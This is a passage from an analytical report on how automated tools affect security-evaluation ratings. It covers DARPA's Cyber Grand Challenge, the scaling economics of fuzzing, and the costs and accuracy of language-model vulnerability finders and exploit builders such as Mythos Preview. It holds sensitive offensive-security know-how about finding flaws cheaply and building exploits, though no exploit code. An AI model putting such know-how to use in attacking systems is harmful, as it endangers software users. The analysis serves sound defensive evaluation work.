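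Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, attributes 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution. These figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, which often brought the fuzzer to the code where fuzzing then found the bug.

Finding a crash was easier than exploiting it. Mechanical Phish compared each crash with a list of types that its builders knew how to exploit, then tried the techniques for the matching type. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues blame programming errors for some of the 67 programs it did not exploit, but they also think the approach was too limited. A human attacker often prepares the program's memory with several harmless steps before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not plan such steps, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to reach a suitable state.

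### Mayhem against people

DEF CON, a large hacker conference in the same city, runs a capture-the-flag tournament. Its organisers adopted the format of DARPA's contest that year and invited the contest's winner, Mayhem. Before the game, DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said that anything but last place would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winning team had 113,555.

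It was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days, and its builders attribute the result partly to technical problems. On ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, they also cite a difference in the programs. As they remember it, DARPA's final had about 100 programs, mostly easy to medium, in eight hours, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen harder ones. Many easy programs suit a machine that can search them all at once, but with a dozen hard ones it matters more whether a player can work out what a program is for and where its author probably made a mistake.

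Shellphish had qualified for both events, so its members used Mechanical Phish alongside their own work. The system took the inputs people gave each program and used them as starting points for its own search. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the system building on human input, and some of them lay deeper in the programs than it could have reached alone. Automation did better here than in Mayhem's last-place finish, but it still depended on human experts.

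### What the contest revealed about time

DARPA presented the challenge as finding and patching flaws within seconds instead of the usual months, but the scoring data suggest that exploits took minutes. The first successful ones appear in the third round, against two programs. That round ended about 17 minutes after the start if the rounds were equally long. The difference between seconds and minutes does not affect a rating. The CEM gives no points for elapsed time of up to a day, so every exploit in the final would have scored 0 on that factor.

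That zero excludes computing time and the work of building the system. A machine with 1,280 cores could use nearly 11,800 core-hours during the final, equal to about 16 months on a single core. Before the final, a dozen members of Shellphish spent about three months building their system. That effort would score 10 points if an evaluator assigned it all to one program, but only 1 if it were divided among all 82.

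The contest couldn't show whether any of this would carry over to products that people use. In the Department of Defense's *DARPA: Autonomous Bug-Hunting Bots Will Lead to Improved Cybersecurity*, Walker acknowledged that the prototypes ran only on a very simple research system, used a huge amount of computing power on small example services, and found bugs less complex than real ones. He compared them to Stanley, the car that won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles but could not have coped with traffic. The machines were also searching small programs for planted bugs, which is easier than searching a large program that may have no bugs to find, as an attacker must.

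Brumley offers some evidence from real software. His research group ran a tool, also called Mayhem, on 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system. Using three years of processor time spread over rented machines, it found 13,875 new bugs at a cost of 28 cents each. It also produced 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands, at $21 each. These prices are far below the $145,000 that one hacker earned in 2016 for breaking three web browsers, but browser makers spend heavily on defence, while the Debian scan took in every program available. Fewer than 2% of the bugs led to such an exploit, and nobody chose in advance which programs those would be in. An attacker who needed to break one particular program would probably have failed.

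After 2016, developers adapted the technology to real systems. GrammaTech, part of the runner-up team, combined more than ten separate tools into a system for modern operating systems (GrammaTech's *Proteus*). Brumley set aside Mayhem's offensive abilities and turned it into a commercial testing product, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. In November 2025 the security company Bugcrowd (2025) announced that it had bought the business, by then called Mayhem Security. DARPA also held a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Its seven finalists released their systems as open source, but those systems are largely unusable as released, according to the abstract of a 2026 paper listed by Vulners.

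### Fuzzing on thousands of machines

Fuzzing had a much greater effect on everyday software than the contest did. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, attribute its popularity partly to how simple it is to set up. The most successful kind is coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the fuzzer keeps track of the code that each input reaches. It works as a loop:

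1. An engineer prepares the program so that it records which branches it takes. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*, describe a second addition, the sanitizer, which inserts checks that expose errors such as reading past the end of a buffer, even when the program would have carried on running.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from a collection, which at the start may hold just a few ordinary examples.
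3. It changes the input at random and runs the program on the result, often more than a thousand times a second.
4. If the changed input makes the program take a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes or a sanitizer check fails, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug.
6. The fuzzer goes back to step 2.

Step 4 lets the fuzzer build on partial success instead of having to guess the whole answer at once. If the program in the four-byte example compares one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. It needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly a thousand in all (if it always changes the right byte), instead of billions. If the program compares all four bytes in one operation, the fuzzer has no partial success to keep and needs help from a solver or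 a lucky example.

In December 2016, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Five months later, it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) in *OSS-Fuzz*. The table adds later totals from Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*; the project's citation file, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms; and a summary of the project's page, *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*.

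| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| 2020 | Over 160 | About 11,000 | Not given |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | Over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Over 13,000 |

ClusterFuzz, the software that distributes this work across Google's machines, also tests Google's own products. By 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser, and Google was using more than 25,000 machines for the two jobs together.

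OSS-Fuzz found about 470 bugs a month from May 2017 to August 2023, and about 670 a month from then until May 2025. Throughout, developers kept changing their programs and engineers kept connecting new parts of them to the service, so the totals don't measure how quickly fuzzing exhausts the bugs in a single, unchanging version, which is what a certificate covers.

Connecting a program to a fuzzer still took skill. A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, while a software library expects other programs to call its functions in a sensible order with valid arguments. Somebody has to write a test harness, a small program that turns the bytes into such calls. That person has to know which functions handle data from outsiders, how to set them up, and whether a crash is the library's fault or the harness's. The fuzzer never tests code that no harness reaches, however many machines it runs on. In *The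 Industrial Age of Hacking*, Clark describes tools like these as needing little human interaction only after "some up-front cost". Language models have since begun to write harnesses too, and SC Media reports that Google found 26 bugs this way.

### More machines, few new bugs

If a fuzzer replaces an expert's time with computing power, the next thing to know is how much an attacker gains by buying more of it. Böhme and Falk tried to measure this. They assume that one machine tries n inputs in the time available and that each input has a fixed probability pᵢ of triggering bug i. All n inputs miss the bug with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of different bugs found is therefore

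S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

with the sum running over all the bugs in the program. An attacker with 2ˣ machines tries 2ˣ times as many inputs in the same time and can expect to find S(2ˣn) bugs, which is S(2ˣn) − S(n) more than before. If the attacker only wants to find as many as one machine did, the time shrinks by a factor of 2ˣ.

How large the gain is depends on how the probabilities are spread. Suppose a program has a long list of bugs, each half as easy to trigger as the one before. One machine hits the first bug once a day on average, the second once every two days, the third once every four days, and so on. The formula then gives these figures:

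| Machines | Expected number of different bugs after one day | Time to match one machine's day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 2.4 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3 hours |
| 16 | 5.3 | 90 minutes |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 84 seconds |

Each doubling of the number of machines adds about one bug. Going from 4.3 bugs to 5.3 takes eight more machines, but going from 11.3 to 12.3 takes another 1,024. Finding the same bugs again, however, gets faster in exact proportion to the number of machines.

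Böhme and Falk found this pattern in more than four years' worth of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran one popular fuzzer, LibFuzzer, for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 25 older programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran another, AFL, for days on six more. They simulated larger fleets rather than running them. For eight machines working for 45 minutes, for example, they took a six-hour run on one machine and divided all its times by eight. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line relating extra discoveries to the number of doublings accounted for more than 98% of the variation. More machines sped up repeat discoveries as much as the formula predicts. One machine needed 5 hours and 55 minutes to crash 166 test runs, and 512 machines would have done it in under a minute.

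Adding machines helped even less with some programs. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The exception was libxml2, a library for reading XML files, where coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster partway through, perhaps because the fuzzer had reached a new region of the code.

The simulation overstates how well large fleets perform because it assumes that all machines share their findings instantly. In a preliminary test without such sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers did not scale much better than 32 without coverage guidance.

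To show what this means for defence, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with its 25,000 machines, runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month. For an attacker with twice Google's enlarged fleet, they estimate a chance of about 15% or less of finding even one. That looks too low. If a hundredfold increase in machines adds five bugs, and each doubling adds the same number, then one doubling adds about 0.75 bugs, which would mean a roughly even chance of finding at least one. The attacker would still need five million machines to get that chance.

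The result is much less comforting for a product that nobody has fuzzed on a large scale. In the numerical example, if a laboratory runs one machine for a day and an attacker runs 1,024, the attacker can expect to find about ten more bugs than the laboratory, and one may be enough for an attack. Renting that many machines for a day is cheap. The cost becomes prohibitive only when the attacker has to search further than a defender who has already spent heavily.

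The law also holds only when a few bugs are easy to hit and many are very hard to hit. If only one bug were left, or all were equally hard to hit, doubling the machines would nearly double the chance of success until discovery became likely. The law further assumes that the fuzzer stays the same. Andrey Konovalov, one of the practitioners Böhme and Falk asked for their views, replied that finding new bugs faster takes a better fuzzer, not more copies of an existing one. Another practitioner pointed out that better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort needed to find a particular bug by orders of magnitude. More machines raise n, while a better method raises pᵢ and may let one machine easily find a bug that was out of reach for a million. This weakens any argument that a rating is safe because of the exponential law, since an attacker can change methods after the laboratory has finished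 testing.

### Estimating what a longer run would find

Even if the method stays the same, an evaluator's fuzzing run that finds no bugs is weak evidence that an attacker who fuzzes for just as long will find none. If 100 million random inputs have triggered no bug, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of triggering one is below about 3 in 100 million per input. If the chance were right at that limit, a second run of the same length would have a 95% probability of hitting a bug.

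Coverage gives the evaluator more data than bug counts do, because new branches turn up far more often than new bugs. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next input will reach a new branch. It is the number of branches that exactly one input has reached, divided by the total number of inputs. If there are five such branches after 100 million inputs, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. At a thousand inputs a second, the fuzzer would reach around four new branches in the next day. When the estimate gets close to zero, more of the same fuzzing is probably a waste of money.

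This estimate assumes that the odds stay fixed, but in coverage-guided fuzzing they change. Every input the fuzzer saves makes some neighbouring code easier to reach, so a count of past discoveries can understate the remaining risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz addressed this problem in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of a million fuzzing sessions, cites later papers on estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach and extrapolating how fast it will get there.

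All such estimates apply to one fuzzer with one harness. An evaluator can use them to justify stopping a run, but not to estimate what a person reading the source code or a fuzzer that produces different inputs would find.

### Why the rating scales survived

Fuzzing sharply reduced the time factor for the bugs it could reach. The network program in Example A scored 21 points because an expert needed between four and five months to attack it. Suppose the expert spent three of those months finding the flaw and six weeks building the exploit. If a fuzzer finds the flaw in a week, the whole attack takes seven weeks. It then scores 7 points for time and 6 for expertise, 13 in total, and the product drops from AVA_VAN level 4 to level 2.

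The points for expertise don't change in this calculation. Someone proficient can start a fuzzer if a harness exists, but the attack as a whole still needs an expert to understand the crash and build on it. The machines that could do this unaided in 2016 succeeded with at most 15 of 82 simplified programs, and with about one in 55 of the bugs they found in Debian.

Such a drop in rating was also unlikely to surprise anyone. Fuzzers were free, and developers and laboratories could run them before an attacker did. A competent evaluation should already have caught any flaw that a week of fuzzing would reveal, and under the exponential law an attacker would need far more computing power to get much further with the same tool. Most of the flaws left in a well-tested product were ones that fuzzers were bad at finding, and the months an expert needed to find them were still a fair measure of attacker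 effort. ENISA could therefore treat fuzzing software as standard equipment and leave the points for time and skill unchanged.

Many of those remaining flaws cause no crash. When the Polish laboratory tried to get an electronic signature for somebody who had not logged in, a fuzzer would not have detected success, because the service would have returned a valid signature and kept running. To notice the problem, a tester has to know what the service is supposed to refuse. Brumley made a similar point about Mayhem, which looked only for the kinds of vulnerability its programmers had specified, while people could invent new ones.

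## How much time and money do language-model bug finders need?

A language-model bug finder is a language model, usually run as an agent with tools, that searches code for vulnerabilities and tests what it finds. It can work out from source code what the programmer intended, so it can look for mistakes that a fuzzer would almost never hit by chance.

The largest public tally comes from Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models. In the year to 2 November 2026, its models produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. These models included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, and others in the same class. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), and the projects' maintainers had fixed 629. Anthropic says human checking limits how fast this work proceeds. The time and money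 that the search takes matter more to an attacker, but developers seldom publish both.

### How the search works

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how a small team at Anthropic ran its searches:

1. Engineers put the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection.
2. The model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet may get a 5.
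3. Engineers start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. Many agents can then work at once without all reporting the same bug.
4. Each agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
5. The agent runs the program to test the hypothesis, then drops it, revises it or confirms it.
6. It reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates the problem.
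7. Another agent reads each report and filters out bugs that are false or too minor to matter.

Almost all the identified flaws came from this procedure, with no human help after the first instruction. Contractors then checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

Step 5 is the main difference from older code scanners, which flag suspicious patterns without running the program. How conclusive the test is depends on the type of flaw. If the model suspects a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, a sanitizer confirms or refutes it automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No such automatic check exists for flaws that cause no crash, such as a signature service signing a request it should have refused. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on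 memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their low rate of false alarms may not hold for other flaws.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented test is DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source programs instead of the small artificial ones in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in projects of up to 4.9 million lines of code. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not reproduce answers from their training data.

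DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, although the maintainers discovered one at about the same time.

Five of the seven systems combined two methods, according to *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of the contest by researchers from Georgia Tech, Texas A&M and elsewhere. In the first method, a language model wrote scripts that produced good starting inputs for a fuzzer. In the second, agents identified suspicious code and tried to construct an input that would trigger a flaw there. When an agent failed, the fuzzer could still start from the agent's near misses. The other two systems relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used language models only in supporting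 roles.

All seven systems also had to remove duplicates, mostly by comparing the chains of function calls that led to each crash. A system called Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

To see how hard the planted flaws were to find, the researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer on them for up to six hours at a time. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, or 34 of 63 overall. The fuzzer therefore missed at least 20 of the 54 flaws that the contestants found. The organisers had supplied the test harnesses and did not score five projects that lacked them.

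DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, defines as the cost of one success. A success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the price of a vulnerability. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, so the same flaws must have counted many times. Dividing the total by the 72 planted and real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. This overstates the cost of discovery because the money also paid for patches, but it leaves out the teams' work in building the systems.

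The final lasted about 143 hours, not the "four hours" given in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team. But one team scored within five minutes of receiving a task, and patches took 45 minutes on average.

Accuracy varied widely. Shellphish's system was right in 95% of its submissions and Theori's in only 44%, although Theori's earned the highest score for demonstrating flaws in Java programs. A team that submits more doubtful findings may discover more flaws, but someone has to weed out the false findings.

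### OpenSSL and Firefox

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, is one of the most heavily audited programs. In January 2026 its developers published 12 vulnerabilities at once, and according to CERT-EU, a system built by the company AISLE had found all of them. The system also found older OpenSSL flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. CERT-EU doesn't report the system's cost or running time, so the result shows what such a system can find but not how much money or time it needs. Anthropic lists another OpenSSL flaw among its own findings and marks it as critical, so AISLE's search did not find every flaw.

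Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to fix them. CERT-EU credits CodeMender with 72 security fixes in open-source projects, but this count doesn't measure how much searching Big Sleep had to do.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code, some of them decades old. Mozilla later tested a newer model, Mythos Preview, on Firefox. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 during these tests, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

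That puts the earlier number at 27 or fewer, far below the 112 real bugs that Anthropic had reported. Mozilla may have fixed some of the 112 in other versions, and not every real bug is a vulnerability. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure the models alone. Even so, hundreds of vulnerabilities remained in a browser that a capable model had just searched. An evaluator who fixes everything one model reports therefore can't assume that the next model will find little.

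### What a search cost with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues report the cost of two searches. In the first, Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

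Each run cost about $20 on average. If every run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding this flaw, an attacker would need 693 runs, or about $14,000, for a 50% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. These figures are rough because the assumed rate is based on a single success and the agents were working on different files. An attacker who would accept any of the findings would pay much less. If there were 40 findings, the search cost $500 per finding.

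Since the flaw only crashes the machine, it might not have counted against a certificate.

The second search covered FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many online services. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000, found several flaws, including one that was 16 years old. That flaw appears only when a single video frame contains tens of thousands of separately coded parts, whereas real frames have a handful. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, but a fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos has almost no chance of producing such a frame. A model that reads the code can detect that a counter may exceed the largest value its table can store. In Böhme and Falk's terms, the change of method raised pᵢ.

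A flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit. They also chose these examples for being especially interesting, so the two searches may not be typical.

A broader test avoids some of that selection. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, or about one for every 12 runs. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275. Google had already fuzzed these projects, many of them for years. Ten of Mythos Preview's runs reached the highest level, complete control of the program's execution, though this is more a measure of exploit building than of discovery.

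Anthropic did all this work over several weeks, but the agents can run in parallel, so if somebody can pay for a thousand at once, the search takes little longer than its slowest run. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reports that Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the new models find vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find.

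The prices are already out of date. By August 2026, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's code-scanning product ran on a later model, Mythos 5. In October the company was offering Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to vetted security teams. CERT-EU estimates that each new model generation has cut the cost of equivalent analysis roughly tenfold. If that held for OpenBSD, the thousand-run search that cost $20,000 would cost about $2,000 one generation later.

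### Project Glasswing and the problem of counting

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

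The claims have grown since then. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Outsiders can't check the figure, because most of the flaws are in the partners' own code and remain confidential. In June, Schneier had already objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. There are good reasons not to publish unfixed flaws, but because of the secrecy, outsiders also don't know how many searches found nothing or what the whole effort cost.

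The open-source findings are easier to examine. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so people can later confirm that it did not alter the details. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had fixed 97, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629, or 12%. Maintainers are mostly volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

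Anthropic's 94.2% rate of valid findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The rate also covers only the reports that outside firms checked, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check.

The model's severity ratings are less certain than whether the bugs it reports are real. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical. An April review of 198 reports was more favourable, with contractors agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

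VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives the harshest assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It could attribute 442 CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck also found 1,670 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes covers every reported finding that it knows maintainers have patched. VulnCheck counts only 217, probably because it relies on ledger entries marked as fixed.

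VulnCheck's most informative example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. An Anthropic scanning service that leaves validation to maintainers produced 34 published reports on it. The curl developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low severity, and they had not yet assessed the other nine. Only 24% of the assessed reports were valid, compared with 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The sample may be skewed, since a project can publish a rejected report immediately but has reason to keep a serious one secret until it has a fix. Still, curl's maintainers know how their program is meant to behave, and an outside reviewer may call something a vulnerability when the maintainers consider it harmless.

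### What false alarms add to the price

The cost of checking can exceed the cost of searching. If a search costs S and yields N reports, each check costs r, and a share v of the reports is valid, then

cost per confirmed flaw = (S + N × r) ÷ (N × v)

Suppose a $20,000 search yields 40 reports and an expert charges $500 to check each one. Each confirmed flaw then costs about $1,060 if 94.2% of the reports are valid, or about $4,170 at curl's rate of 24%.

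These figures are for a defender who has to check every report, but an attacker can stop at the first useful one. Even if only 24% of reports are valid, the attacker would need to check about four on average to find a valid flaw, at a cost of $2,000. False alarms therefore burden the attacker much less than the defender, although the valid flaw may be useless for an attack.

CERT-EU reports that curl closed its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, in January 2026. In April, HackerOne stopped accepting submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. Both were receiving more AI-generated reports than they could handle, some of them real discoveries and others worthless.

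### The UK government's hackathons

In spring 2026 the British government tried several models on its own published code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations built their own tools. In a month the teams produced 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that let outsiders bypass a login, obtain data or run commands on government systems. Tokens, the units developers charge by, cost £13,000 ($17,467 according to Muncaster (2026), *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*).

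That is about £32 per finding, but some of the 407 were problems the departments already knew about and had contained. The figure also leaves out salaries. One team passed each set of code through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and then a person checked every line of the result. If an engineer earning £50 an hour had spent just one hour on each finding, the labour would have cost more than £20,000.

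The centre concluded that the design of the tools mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. In the Firefox results, however, a newer model found many times more flaws than an older one. Experts had already been searching Firefox for years, so the government code may have contained more flaws that any good model could find.

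Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate two-week test on a copy of its own cloud platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach data the researcher should not see. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

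Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method for AISI to start, but it took the most staff time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, which AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through. Many of the reports described problems that were less serious than rated, impossible to exploit, or already blocked elsewhere in the system. Agents that tested suspected bugs on the running system gave clearer results but took more work to set up.

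In both British tests, and in the searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, the testers could read the source code. Most of the published prices therefore apply more directly to products like the one in Example A, which anybody can download and study, than to products whose developers keep the code secret.

### The effect on the public record

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is growing faster, as would be expected if models are finding so many flaws. New CVE records rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. These figures come from a September 2026 analysis by Google's threat intelligence group, summarised in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

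The timing suggests that AI contributed, but the count doesn't measure how much, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Anthropic's 442 records average 63 a month, about 1% of an increase of nearly 5,700, so most of the growth must have come from other people, whether or not they used AI. The catalogue also misses some AI discoveries, because cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a record.

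Google identified vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered. Half of them allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on the victim's machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point their tools at infrastructure and code that guards sensitive privileges. The figures do not show that a model is inherently biased toward serious flaws or is better at finding them than a person searching the same code.

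Google's own risk ratings also show a smaller gap in flaws above medium risk than the 50% suggests. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk and 58% as medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group above medium.

Few vulnerabilities lead to known attacks, however they were found. Google saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. An AI agent called Hacktron found one that was exploited, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers were using it within four days of its publication.

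### Time, cost and human help

The costs in this table cover model use and, for the AI Cyber Challenge, cloud computing. They exclude salaries and the cost of building the systems. "Not given" means the developer or agency reporting the result gives no figure.

| Result | Elapsed time | Cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025: 54 planted and 18 real flaws | About 143 hours | $359,000 for seven systems | None during the final; organisers supplied test harnesses |
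| AISLE, OpenSSL, January 2026: 12 flaws | Not given | Not given | Not given; CERT-EU calls the system autonomous |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD: a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Not given; agents can run side by side | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs; under $50 for the successful run | One instruction at the start; experts checked serious findings before reporting them |
| Mythos Preview, FFmpeg: a 16-year-old flaw and several others | Not given; agents can run side by side | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | As for OpenBSD |
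| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150: 271 flaws | Not given | Not given | Mozilla's staff ran the tests and fixed the flaws |
| Glasswing, to 22 May 2026: over 10,000 high or critical flaws | About six weeks | Not given | Staff at about 50 partner organisations |
| Anthropic's open-source searches, to 2 November 2026: 37,966 candidates, 6,009 confirmed | One year | Not given | Six outside firms checked 6,376 candidates |
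| UK government hackathons, 2026: 407 findings | One month | £13,000 | Teams from nine organisations built the tools and checked results |
| AISI's cloud platform: a five-step attack and other flaws | Two weeks | Under £1,000 in all; under £150 for the five-step attack | Engineers set up the agents, guided some of them and checked the reports |

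## Can a less skilled attacker now do an expert's work?

Both rating scales give points for an attacker's expertise separately from the time an attack takes. If AI only speeds up experts, an attack loses points for time, but if AI does the expert's part for someone less skilled, it loses points for expertise too. On the CEM's scale, replacing an expert with a proficient attacker removes 3 points, and with a layman, 6. The rating bands are only four to six points wide, so even a 3-point drop can lower a product's rating by a level.

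ENISA distinguishes a proficient attacker, who follows a prepared procedure, from an expert, who devises attacks or builds them from new research. By this distinction, AI removes the need for an expert if it can devise attacks, or build them from new research, for a user who can't.

### Building a working exploit

Until spring 2026, language models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at building exploits unaided. Mythos Preview changed that within a couple of months. In a test on the Firefox browser, the models started from 50 groups of crashes and tried to gain full control of the program. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with the model, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. Without two easy bugs, Mythos Preview's rate fell to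 4.4%, although it still made partial progress in most attempts.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two broader academic benchmarks. David Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, created one of them, ExploitBench, with Seunghyun Lee. It contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, and software checks how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary commands. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, and no other model reached it.

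The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee had discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complex. Under ENISA's definitions, building such an exploit is an expert's work. Bugcrowd, where Brumley now works, compares the model's skill to a trained specialist's.

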